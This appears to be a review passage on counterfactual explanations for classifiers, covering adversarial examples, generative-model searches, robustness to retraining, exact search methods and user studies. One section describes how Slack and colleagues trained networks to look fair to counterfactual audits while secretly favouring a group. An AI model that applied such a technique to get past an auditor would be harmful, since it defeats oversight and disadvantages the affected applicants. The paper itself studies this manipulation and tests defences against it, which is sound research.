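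## Does a counterfactual show how the model really decides?

Researchers can test whether a method's explanations are faithful to the classifier by planting a bias and counting how often the method reveals it. Validity is a much weaker requirement, because a valid counterfactual shows only that the classifier gives a different answer for one input. People who see it usually infer that the visible changes caused the new answer and that the classifier relies on those features in general, but either inference can be wrong.

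Even a perfectly faithful counterfactual may be useless. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs in pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is above 0. One picture of a dog scores −1. A search can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower all the others by 0.01. Each change adds 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 1 and bring the picture to the decision boundary. If the changes are slightly larger, the classifier answers "cat".

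This is the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance. It is also faithful, since the classifier gives every pixel the same influence. But the two pictures of the dog look the same to a viewer, because no pixel has changed by much more than 1% of the brightness range.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The altered picture is an adversarial example because it still shows a dog but the classifier now labels it "cat". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ even though the same search can produce both. A counterfactual has to be as close to the query as possible, while an adversarial example can lie anywhere within a chosen distance but has to be misclassified. A classifier that never makes mistakes would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For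 instance, the closest picture to a 3 that it labels "9" would really be a 9.

The altered dog fits both definitions. Freiesleben explains that this happens so often with photographs because training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. The nearest input with a different label therefore usually lies where the classifier has seen no examples and is unreliable. Tables have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so a search is less likely to end up in such a region.

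Adversarial examples also exist for tabular data. In Freiesleben's example, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The bank would call this a trick, but a developer would learn from it that the model relies on the number of pets. A counterfactual is therefore not a defective explanation just because the model misclassifies it. If the model has learned a bad rule, a faithful counterfactual may well be an input that it gets wrong.

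Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They argue that a counterfactual explains something only if its features mean something to people, and single pixels don't. Freiesleben replies that researchers have built adversarial examples from meaningful table columns, and understandable counterfactuals from pixels. The definitions do differ, but meaning is the better guide to whether an explanation is useful. It explains why the claim about pets is informative and the altered dog is not, although the classifier gets both wrong.

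Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular methods of the two kinds give the same result. For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, the search by Wachter and colleagues, with squared straight-line distance, changes the query by

δ = w · (s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ)

Here s is the target score, and λ multiplies the distance term, so a smaller λ allows a larger change. DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, changes the query by

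δ = −w · f(x) / ‖w‖²

DeepFool and the counterfactual search move the input in the same direction. If the target score is 0, the two changes become equal as λ approaches 0. In the pixel example, ‖w‖² is 1, so DeepFool moves every pixel by 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the counterfactual search moves every pixel by 0.009 and stops just short of the boundary, at a score of −0.09. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the two changes are exactly equal at λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1). This contradicts their own formula for δ, and in the pixel example it would require dividing by zero.

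The second result concerns C-CHVAE, which searches a VAE's latent space for counterfactuals, and an attack that searches a GAN's latent space. The two methods solve the same problem if they use the same encoder and generator and every feature can change. So using a generator is not enough to distinguish an explanation from an attack.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on neural networks trained on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. For each pair of methods, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the two rankings, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' search and two attacks that also alter features directly, and 0.98 to 1.00 between the two latent-space methods. Between a direct method and a latent-space method, it was only 0.63 to 0.74. The space a method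 searches evidently affects the result more than whether the method was designed to explain or to attack.

### Searching in a generative model's coordinates

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain mathematically why a latent search tends to produce visible changes. They use a normalising flow g, which turns a latent vector z into a picture x and can recover z exactly from x. Their method converts the query into z, repeatedly moves z in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for the desired class until that probability reaches 99%, and converts the result back into a picture.

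To see the effect of one step on the picture, let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each pixel responds to each latent number. An ordinary search moves x along the classifier's gradient, ∇f. A small latent step moves it along

J Jᵀ ∇f

Suppose the data have two features, and real examples typically vary by 1 in the first and by 0.01 in the second. A suitable flow multiplies the first latent number by 1 and the second by 0.01. If the classifier's gradient is (1, 10), an ordinary search mainly changes the second feature and soon leaves the range of real data. The latent search multiplies the gradient's two components by 1 and 0.0001, which gives (1, 0.001), so it changes almost only the first feature.

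Dombrowski and colleagues proved that this holds in general for a flow that fits the data well. As the real data concentrate on a thin surface, the part of each step that leads away from the surface shrinks to zero. They tested this with points on a helix in three-dimensional space, divided into an upper and a lower class. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the latent search.

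In the two-feature example, the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, and the latent search doesn't show this. Whether that makes the search less faithful depends on what the explanation is for. Among real examples, typical variation in the first feature changes the score by 1, while typical variation in the second changes it by only 0.1, so the latent search correctly identifies what matters for ordinary inputs. Someone worried about attacks or faulty sensors also needs to know about the classifier's sensitivity to the second feature.

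The latent search turned hair blond in photographs and enlarged the heart in chest X-rays, while the ordinary search added noise. Dombrowski and colleagues then gave the altered pictures to separately trained, simpler classifiers, which recognised the new class much more often in the latent search's pictures. They ran a similar test on a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping mall. The ordinary search made this network detect people where there were none, but a second counting network did not make this error.

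This test shows that a picture contains genuine features of the new class, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If the target classifier had a peculiar shortcut, a counterfactual that exposed it would fail the test, because the second classifier would not respond to the shortcut. Rodríguez and colleagues used the opposite criterion for DiVE and counted an edit as successful only if the second network did not change its answer. Their criterion is more useful for finding a classifier's faults, while requiring the classifiers to agree suits someone who wants convincing examples of a class.

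### What a generator can add or leave out

A generator can make changes that have nothing to do with the classifier. When Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the flow with a GAN, they first had to find a latent vector that reproduced the photograph. The reproductions got one person's arm wrong and changed detailed backgrounds. Anyone comparing the counterfactual with the original photograph could mistake these errors for part of the explanation, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the counterfactual with the GAN's reproduction instead.

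Monteiro and colleagues' composition and reversibility tests can measure such errors, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses both for diffusion models. It also measures how well an edit preserves a person's identity. To exclude reproduction error, it compares the edited picture with the result of an edit that should change nothing. None of these tests involves the target classifier, so they can show that a generator is unreliable but not that an explanation is faithful.

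Other unwanted changes appear only when the generator edits an attribute. Suppose half the young people and half the old people in a set of photographs wear glasses. One generator changes a person's age without changing their glasses, while another also adds glasses to everyone without them and removes them from everyone else. Both produce young and old faces with glasses half the time, so comparing their images with the real photographs can't tell them apart. But every age edit from the second generator would suggest that glasses matter. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves the general result that generators can match the same distribution of images and still produce different counterfactuals. A good FID score therefore doesn't rule out these unwanted changes.

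Some diffusion methods guide the edit with a helper classifier, which is another possible source of error. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* describes a way to reduce that classifier's influence.

A generator can also fail to show a cue that the classifier uses. StylEx, for example, could reproduce the retinal lesions only after training with the classifier. The proof by Dombrowski and colleagues does not rule this out for GANs and VAEs, because it assumes the generator can produce every real picture. Omissions are harder to notice than additions, since nothing in the picture shows that a cue is missing.

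### Undoing changes and planting cues

Undoing each change separately and running the classifier again can reveal which changes were unnecessary. Suppose a face needs 1.5 more points to be classified as old, and an edit adds glasses worth 1 point, grey hair worth 1 point and a darker background worth nothing. Removing either the glasses or the grey hair changes the answer back to "young", but restoring the original background does not, so the darker background is not part of the explanation.

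Undoing each change separately can mislead if the edit goes well past the boundary. If the face had needed only 0.9 points, removing either the glasses or the grey hair alone would have left the answer at "old", as if neither mattered. A better procedure undoes the changes in turn and restores only those that turn out to be necessary. If it started with the glasses, it would remove them but keep the grey hair. The reverse order would keep the glasses instead, so it is worth trying several orders.

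A counterfactual that is as close as possible passes this test, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a closer one. Freiesleben argues similarly for requiring maximal closeness. If a loan applicant's counterfactual also changes her gender, she will think that gender affected the decision, even if the model ignores it. Most image methods don't meet this requirement. The latent search by Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, continues until the classifier is 99% confident, with no penalty for distance.

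Second-order validity, the measure Guo and colleagues used for CounterNet, is a limited version of the undoing test. It reverses all the small changes to a table row at once, so it can show that they were necessary as a group but not which ones mattered. For pictures, the undoing test requires either a generator with separate controls or a way to copy regions back from the original photograph.

Undoing the changes in a counterfactual can't reveal a cue that the counterfactual left out. To check for missing cues, a researcher can train a classifier on data with a deliberate flaw and see whether the explanations show it. In a simple example suggested by Dombrowski and colleagues, a classifier learns to tell circles from squares using data where all the circles are twice as large as the squares. A map of important pixels would highlight the shapes without revealing that their size mattered.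 A counterfactual would show a larger square or a smaller circle.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on a smile detector with a planted cue of this kind, and DiVE's edits revealed the bias but understated it. But a single planted cue is a fairly easy test, because the researcher usually chooses something the generator can draw, and real shortcuts may be subtler.

Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, reviewed earlier image methods and found that several papers using GANs had not properly evaluated faithfulness. They try to make their own explanations faithful by changing the classifier's internal values instead of its input. The classifiers they study contain filters that respond to particular patterns, and those in the last layer of filters often respond to whole objects or concepts. Their method finds a small set of these filters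 that, when strengthened, change the classifier's answer to the desired class. A decoder trained to reconstruct pictures from the filters' values then turns the altered values into a picture.

The altered filters do affect the decision, so that part of the explanation is faithful by construction. The decoded picture is less certain to be faithful, because the decoder was trained only on unaltered values and may add errors. A developer can check the picture by running the classifier on it. If the classifier does not assign it to the desired class, the picture has lost or distorted what the filters represented.

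### Counterfactuals that fail after retraining

Two neural networks trained on the same data can have different decision boundaries if they start from different random weights. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how much this affects counterfactuals. For each of six datasets, they trained a base network, generated counterfactuals for it, and trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then recorded how often the new networks' predictions for a counterfactual differed from the base network's.

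The table compares a search for the nearest counterfactual, a search through a VAE's latent space, and Stable Neighbor Search, which Black and colleagues propose as a remedy. Stable Neighbor Search starts from the results of the first search. The Cardiotocography dataset consists of fetal heart recordings, and the Warfarin dataset concerns doses of a blood thinner.

| Dataset | Nearest: failures | Nearest: distance | VAE: failures | VAE: distance | Stable Neighbor: failures | Stable Neighbor: distance |
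|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 4.49 | 35% | 7.15 | 6% | 6.23 |
| Seizure | 77% | 8.23 | 11% | 13.66 | 13% | 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 49% | 0.06 | 6% | 1.07 | 0% | 0.21 |
| Warfarin | 30% | 0.54 | 1% | 2.62 | 0% | 0.90 |
| HELOC | 61% | 0.11 | 15% | 1.35 | 0% | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 72% | 2.65 | 20% | 4.24 | 4% | 4.68 |

Counterfactuals from an attack called projected gradient descent failed most often, at a rate of 94% on Seizure. Even removing one training example, with the same random start, made 27% to 64% of the nearest counterfactuals fail. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) suggests that counterfactuals resembling real data may be more likely to stay valid when the model changes, which fits the VAE search's lower failure rates.

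Distance from the query is a poor guide to how safe a deep network's counterfactual is. It explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on any dataset, and no more than 6% on five of the six. Counterfactuals farther from the query are safer for linear models, but a deep network's decision boundary bends, so moving away from one part of it can bring the input closer to another.

Stable Neighbor Search looks near an existing counterfactual for a point x′ that maximises

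∫₀¹ σ(t x′) dt

where σ is the network's confidence in the desired class. As t goes from 0 to 1, the input t x′ moves in a straight line from the all-zero input to x′, so the integral is the average confidence along that line. Suppose confidence reaches 90% at two candidate points. If it rises steadily from 10% on the way to the first, the average is 50%. If it stays at 10% until just before the second, the average is little more than 10%. The method prefers the first point because a small shift in the boundary is less likely to change its prediction.

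Black and colleagues derive this rule from a theorem about retraining only the last layer of a network. The theorem limits how much the network's gradients can change but doesn't limit how often counterfactuals fail, so the support for the method comes mainly from the experiments. The all-zero input is also an arbitrary starting point, whose meaning depends on how the developer scales the data. Stability can require much larger changes to the input. On HELOC, the stable counterfactuals were about 16 times as far from the query as the counterfactuals the method started from.

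A counterfactual that fails on the next network may still have described the first one correctly. An applicant who needs advice for next year should prefer a stable counterfactual, which RoCourseNet aims to produce. An auditor examining one particular network may learn more from an unstable counterfactual, since it can reveal something peculiar to that network.

### Models built to pass an audit

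An auditor can use counterfactuals to check whether two groups have to make equally large changes to get a loan. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks that appear fair in such a check but favour one group. Their method works because where a gradient search gets stuck depends on where it starts. From an ordinary applicant's data, the search ends at a distant counterfactual. If the model's owner first adds a small secret change δ to the data, the search ends at a much closer one. In one example, δ adds half a year to a man's age.

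Training has two stages. The first finds a small δ that makes the network approve rejected members of the favoured group, while keeping the network accurate. The second fixes δ and adjusts the network so that counterfactuals are about equally far away for both groups without δ, but close for the favoured group when δ is added. The second stage requires knowing how the counterfactuals found by the search change with the network's weights. Slack and colleagues calculate this from the search's objective, without access to its code.

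In a dataset for predicting violent crime in American communities, mostly Black communities were the disadvantaged group. With Wachter and colleagues' search, the average distance was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would see almost no difference. Adding δ reduced the distance for the other communities to 1.8. The network's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network. With three other search methods, adding δ cut the distance by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On the German Credit dataset, it cut the distance by a factor of about 2 with all four methods.

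The deception did not always work. With DiCE, the two groups' averages on the crime data were 49.6 and 42.6, a gap that might have made an auditor suspicious. For a search guided by typical examples on German Credit, the paper reports a difference of only 0.06 between the groups, but the averages it gives are 10.5 and 14.0.

Every counterfactual the auditor sees in this scheme is valid but misleading, because much closer ones exist. Checking validity would therefore not expose the scheme. Checking realism would not help much either, since the manipulated networks' counterfactuals were about as realistic as an ordinary network's.

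Slack and colleagues tested three defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the query reduced the advantage that δ gave to a factor of 1.2, though the network's accuracy was only 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the manipulation, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter as many parameters was harder to manipulate, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%. The owner also has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because auditors often publish their procedures, but did not test whether a network built to deceive one search also deceives another.

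### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

A model that was not built to mislead can also have many counterfactuals that are equally good by the chosen measure. In the pixel example, any set of changes in the right directions reaches the boundary if the changes add up to 100, and all these sets are equally close in Manhattan distance. One set changes all 10,000 pixels by 0.01, and another turns 100 pixels from black to white or white to black. Freiesleben calls this by its established name, the Rashomon effect, and notes that such explanations are often incompatible with one another.

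Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may be too restrictive. Others select one by its relevance or simplicity. Freiesleben regards the question as open, because anyone offering several must still decide how many and which ones. The choice also gives power to whoever makes it. A bank that doesn't want to discuss its use of postcodes can show an applicant a valid counterfactual that changes only income. An auditor can guard against this by generating explanations independently and asking for counterfactuals in which a particular feature must change.

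### Finding the closest counterfactual with certainty

Some of these problems arise because ordinary searches don't reliably find the nearest counterfactual. On four of the six datasets that Black and colleagues tested, projected gradient descent found closer counterfactuals than the search designed to minimise straight-line distance. *PICE*, by Villani, Albini and colleagues, describes a method guaranteed to find the closest one for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input).

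Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region it is a simple linear function. For example, a network with one input and two units might compute

score = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, −x − 2) − 1

Between −2 and 1, the score is −1. Above 1 it is x − 2, reaching zero at x = 2, and below −2 it is −x − 3, reaching zero at x = −3. The score is flat around a query at x = 0, so the gradient gives a search no direction to follow. PICE lists all three regions, finds any decision boundary points in them, and returns the nearest one, x = 2.

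Villani and colleagues tested PICE on networks with three layers of seven units each. On Adult, its counterfactuals were an average straight-line distance of 0.064 from the query, compared with 0.687 for Wachter and colleagues' search, so their search went more than ten times as far as necessary. PICE took about 64 seconds per query, and their search took 0.3 seconds. A faster version of PICE, which examines only regions around randomly chosen points near the query, took 0.7 seconds, but it lacks the guarantee, and its average distance rose to 0.507.

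The guarantee applies to the network's numerical inputs, so a counterfactual may give someone a small fraction of a different occupation. When Villani and colleagues converted such results to whole categories, PICE lost most of its advantage on Adult. Its average distance, under a measure suited to categories, was 6.76, compared with 7.01 for the ordinary search. On a dataset of consumer loans, the exact counterfactuals changed 64 encoded features on average. These changes were tiny, like those to the altered dog, and nobody could act on them. A version of PICE that limits the search to a few features changed only three, but it found a counterfactual for 87% of queries instead of all of them, and the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.13.

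An exact search would defeat the scheme of Slack and colleagues, who themselves call for explanations with such guarantees. But their manipulated networks had four layers of 200 units, and the number of regions can grow very quickly with network size. The full version of PICE is therefore unlikely to be practical for these networks, let alone large image classifiers.

The closest counterfactual also lies exactly on the decision boundary, so an applicant who falls slightly short of it gets refused again. Villani and colleagues offer a version that goes a little farther in the same direction. Since PICE locates all the boundaries, a developer could also calculate the distance from the new point to the nearest boundary, which is how far the applicant can miss that point and still be accepted. This margin would hold only for the current network, because retraining moves the boundaries.

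## Do counterfactual explanations help people?

The psychological case for counterfactual explanations starts from how people ask for reasons. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, and a counterfactual answers that question. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, credit Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences with the point that people expect explanations to draw this kind of contrast.

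People also use counterfactuals to judge causes. Suppose a runner with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another one without that side effect. If the other painkiller also causes fatigue, they blame the first one less, because the runner would have been tired either way.

An explanation that suits the way people think may still not help them. It could help them predict the model's decisions, find its errors, or act on its advice more successfully. It could also raise their satisfaction and trust without doing any of these things.

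In 2021, Keane, Kenny, Delaney and Smyth reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactual explanations and found little evidence from users. Only 36 of the 117 papers they examined (31%) included a user study. 25 papers (21%) tested a particular method on people, and only seven compared one method with another. Most researchers relied on computed measures such as proximity, assuming that people would find a nearby counterfactual plausible. Keane and colleagues point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but the comparison is meaningless. They knew of no user study that showed which measure of distance matches people's judgement.

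The main papers on the four approaches fit this pattern, since none of the five rests its case on a user study.

### Predicting what the model will do

The best evidence that counterfactual explanations help people comes from studies of prediction. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested 127 people on an app's decisions about drivers' blood alcohol. Participants saw some of the app's decisions with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or plain descriptions, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Their predictions were more accurate after counterfactual explanations than after plain descriptions. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) cite two experiments by the group behind the 2022 study, with more than 330 people in total, as evidence that counterfactuals also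 work better than causal explanations.

Counterfactual explanations had a slight advantage over causal ones, which is unsurprising because the two are so similar. In an example from *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), the causal explanation for a loan refusal is that the applicant requested a high amount, and the counterfactual explanation is that a lower amount would have led to approval. Both identify the same feature and the direction in which it matters.

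People can also predict many decisions about drinking and driving from what they already know about alcohol. A control group shows how well they predict from this knowledge alone. Celar and Byrne went further and compared explanations in a familiar domain with those in an unfamiliar one, where participants have less relevant knowledge.

Most user studies of counterfactuals use tabular data, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) points out, so there is less evidence about images. The StylEx user test, for instance, did not ask people to predict the classifier's outputs.

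### Finding the model's errors

Results on finding errors are less encouraging. The user study in *ACTER* (2024) used a program that drives on a simulated highway. Participants saw examples of its crashes with explanations and answered ten test questions. The counterfactual explanations, which showed the program taking different earlier actions, did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

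Explanations can also fail to protect people from bad advice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised diabetics about insulin. People followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. In Lee and Chew's study of clinical decisions, however, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with feature-importance scores. The effect probably depends on the task and on what users already know.

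In 2019, Dodge and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for biased and unbiased classifiers, and counterfactuals affected people's responses the most. But a large effect isn't necessarily an improvement. People should judge a classifier more harshly if a counterfactual shows that changing an applicant's race would change the decision. But if the counterfactual changes only income, they may conclude too quickly that the classifier ignores race.

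None of these experiments tests the most important use of the image methods, in which a developer looks through edited faces for a shortcut the network relies on, such as glasses. Developers are experts, so the null result in *ACTER* may not apply to them.

### Acting on the advice

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested whether counterfactuals help people turn a rejection into an acceptance. Online participants played a college career counsellor. Each task showed a student's rejected internship application, with a rating of 0 to 5 stars in each of four skills, and feedback explaining the rejection. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to a skill. The student was at risk of eviction, so participants had to get them accepted as soon as possible,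 and faster successful plans earned participants a larger bonus.

In the first experiment, with 100 people, the feedback was either the nearest application the model would accept or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The model and the explanations did not include the timetable. In some tasks, the courses the counterfactual suggested fitted into two semesters. In others they took three, although a different successful plan would have taken two. Another experiment, with 102 people, compared the ranked list with a pair of counterfactuals and included tasks in which only one of the pair fitted into two semesters.

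| | One counterfactual | Ranked list, same experiment | Two counterfactuals | Ranked list, same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that succeeded | 78.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters, when the advice fitted the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters, when one of two counterfactuals fitted | not tested | not tested | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Semesters, when the advice did not fit | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
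| Participants who preferred this format | 74% | 26% | 75% | 25% |

The averages for semesters cover only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters. An average of 2.90 therefore means that about nine in ten took three semesters, compared with about half for the ranked list. Most people copied the counterfactual's courses even when these took too long. People given the list had to work out a plan themselves, and they mentioned the student's deadline more often when describing how they chose.

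Yet about three-quarters of the participants preferred counterfactuals, praising them as specific and easy to use. Participants again preferred a format that didn't help them plan faster when Upadhyay and colleagues added bars to the ranked list to show how much each skill counted. The bars were preferred by 76%, but plans made with the bars took slightly longer when the most important skill was not available in the first semester (2.62 semesters, compared with 2.52 for the plain list). A lender that surveyed only applicants' satisfaction would choose the format that produced slower plans.

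The results partly support Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to offer several counterfactuals. Showing people two counterfactuals raised their success rate considerably, and they usually picked the faster one when the two differed. But when neither was fast enough, most people still followed one.

Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately created the conflict with the timetable, so their experiments show that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans but not how often this happens. They argue that such conflicts are common in practice because no model has data on everything that matters to an applicant. For instance, a parent may be unable to work the extra shifts that a counterfactual implies but able to use less of their credit limit by paying more bills by debit card. The participants were also advising invented students, and people might think harder about their own applications.

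### Mistaking the model for the world

Tešić and Hahn tested whether people treat facts about a model as facts about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend named Tom who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also received a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

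Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each change as a way for Tom to raise his salary. The group with counterfactuals gave higher ratings than the other two. Participants also rated how well each factor predicts salary, and the counterfactuals had no significant effect on these ratings beyond that of the AI's prediction. So the counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend office plants and penthouse apartments as ways to raise a salary, beyond any change in how well they thought these factors predict one.

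The effect was small overall, and it did not appear for an advanced degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, probably because people already thought these affected pay. This makes it hard to use people's reactions to judge advice such as CounterNet's suggestion of a doctorate and shorter hours, since some of it may match what they already believe.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't show what causes a higher salary. The note reduced the recommendations to about the level of the groups that had seen no counterfactuals. A lender could easily add such a note, but it would give applicants a reason to ignore the lender's advice, so the lender would also need to tell them which changes are likely to work.

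### The nearest change, the fewest changes or the most practical one?

Choudhury and colleagues, who include two of CounterNet's inventors, used imaginary loan applications to test whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. If they did, proximity would be a good substitute for asking them. In a pilot study, 20 people each chose between two suggestions in 20 cases. One suggestion was closer to the application by the usual measure, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

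Participants chose the suggestion that was closer by the usual distance measure in 64% of cases. Choudhury and colleagues rightly see this as evidence of the measure's limits, but it still predicted people's choices better than the researchers' own judgment of which changes are difficult. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than borrow less, a preference the researchers had not anticipated when they set their weights. Participants chose the suggestion with fewer changes about 69% of the time.

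The main study gave each person their own weights. In the first of two interviews, 41 people chose between pairs of suggestions, and Choudhury and colleagues used these choices to estimate how hard each person found each feature to change. The weighted distance adds up, over all features,

weight × size of change / range of the feature

Suppose one suggestion raises income by 10% of its range and another reduces the loan by 15% of its range. Without weights, the first is closer (0.10 versus 0.15), but for someone who finds income three times as hard to change as the loan, the income change counts as 0.30 and the second is closer. In the second interview, participants chose the suggestion that was closer by their personal weights 80% of the time.

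The weights come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that a person would rather change feature i than feature j to

e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ))

The difficulty weight is −βᵢ. Adding the same number to every β leaves these probabilities unchanged but can change which suggestion is closer. With weights of 3 for income and 1 for the loan, the smaller loan is closer. Adding 10 to both weights makes the income change closer, at a distance of 1.30 compared with 1.65 for the smaller loan. Researchers have to choose this constant, and their choice affects what the model predicts. The 80% figure suggests that the weights worked reasonably well here.

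People also had limits on the changes they would accept. One participant rejected any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments, and another considered a raise of more than 20% unrealistic without a new job. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose a two-step model, in which people first discard any suggestion that exceeds one of their limits and then choose the closest remaining suggestion according to their own weights. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but those choices came from the same interviews that had inspired it. Rounding the numbers in a suggestion made no difference to people's choices.

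Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, used a larger sample and more realistic profiles. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan, collected details such as job, education and working hours, and told everyone two weeks later that their hypothetical application had failed. Each person then rated five suggested plans on whether the plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

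Neither the size nor the number of the changes was detectably related to how reasonable people found the explanation. Some people rejected very small changes as implausible. One plan changed only the hours of teleworking, from 0–2 to 2–4 a day, and the participant commented "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. Another participant gave the top rating to an explanation that compared an ordinary employee with a company president. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off.

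The finding about reasonable explanations has a serious limitation, because the suggested changes didn't address why the loans were refused. Every application failed because the loan was a third of the applicant's income and a hidden rule capped loans at a quarter. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles so that it would not dominate the suggestions. Each plan listed other ways the applicant differed from a real person with a high enough income. People were therefore right to doubt that more teleworking would get them a loan, and their scepticism is not evidence against small changes that reflect a model's actual reasons.

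In experiments that Keane and colleagues reviewed, people preferred explanations with two or three changes over explanations with only one. People learning how a system works may have different needs from people applying for a loan. In 2022, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer found that players of an abstract game learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones.

Proximity and sparsity are therefore rough guides to what an applicant will accept, and they are more useful with personal weights and limits. Generators such as MCS and CounterNet cannot easily accommodate these, because their training fixes one measure of distance for everybody. A lender could instead generate many candidates and rank them by each applicant's own weights. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, note that nobody had seriously benchmarked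 measures of effort, either computationally or with people.

An auditor has no reason to prefer changes that are easy to make. A counterfactual that changes only age is useless as advice, but it may reveal age discrimination.

### What would count as good evidence of usefulness?

A good study measures how well people perform the task that the explanation is supposed to support. Satisfaction is easier to measure, and *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) predicts it from people's ratings of an explanation's qualities. This could reduce the need for expensive user studies, but in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments, a computed satisfaction score would have been higher for the format that led to slower plans.

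Researchers should test whether people understand a model by showing them explanations, then removing the explanations and having them predict the model's decisions in new cases. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) uses this design, with a training phase followed by a test without feedback. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), participants predict which of several cases will make the model more confident, and one group sees no explanation. The test should also include cases where the model's decisions go against common sense, since people can predict sensible decisions without understanding the model.

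*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimate house prices with an AI model's help. Its hypothesis is that counterfactuals that give ranges of values rather than single values will best promote understanding and increase reliance on the model. More reliance is an improvement only when the model is right, so the results are most informative if researchers report them separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

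Researchers could test the image methods by training ten face classifiers, five of which rely on glasses to judge age. Developers would try to identify the biased ones using edited pictures, ordinary photographs with the classifier's answers, or a map of important pixels, with equal time for each condition. The unbiased classifiers are essential because a developer who called every classifier biased would catch all five biased ones but be wrong about the other five.

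For loan decisions, the best test would follow real applicants until they reapply. It would compare counterfactuals with a ranked list of reasons and with no explanation, and record how many people got the loan, how long they took and how much they spent. It should also record whether borrowers could repay, since someone who meets the model's criteria without becoming better able to repay could end up worse off than if they had been refused.

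## Can counterfactuals explain large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that this makes counterfactual explanations harder to define. A loan classifier has two possible outputs with a boundary between them, whereas an LLM can write endless different texts, and two runs on the same prompt can give different ones. It is therefore pointless to ask what change to the prompt would change the output, because the output may change even when the prompt stays the same.

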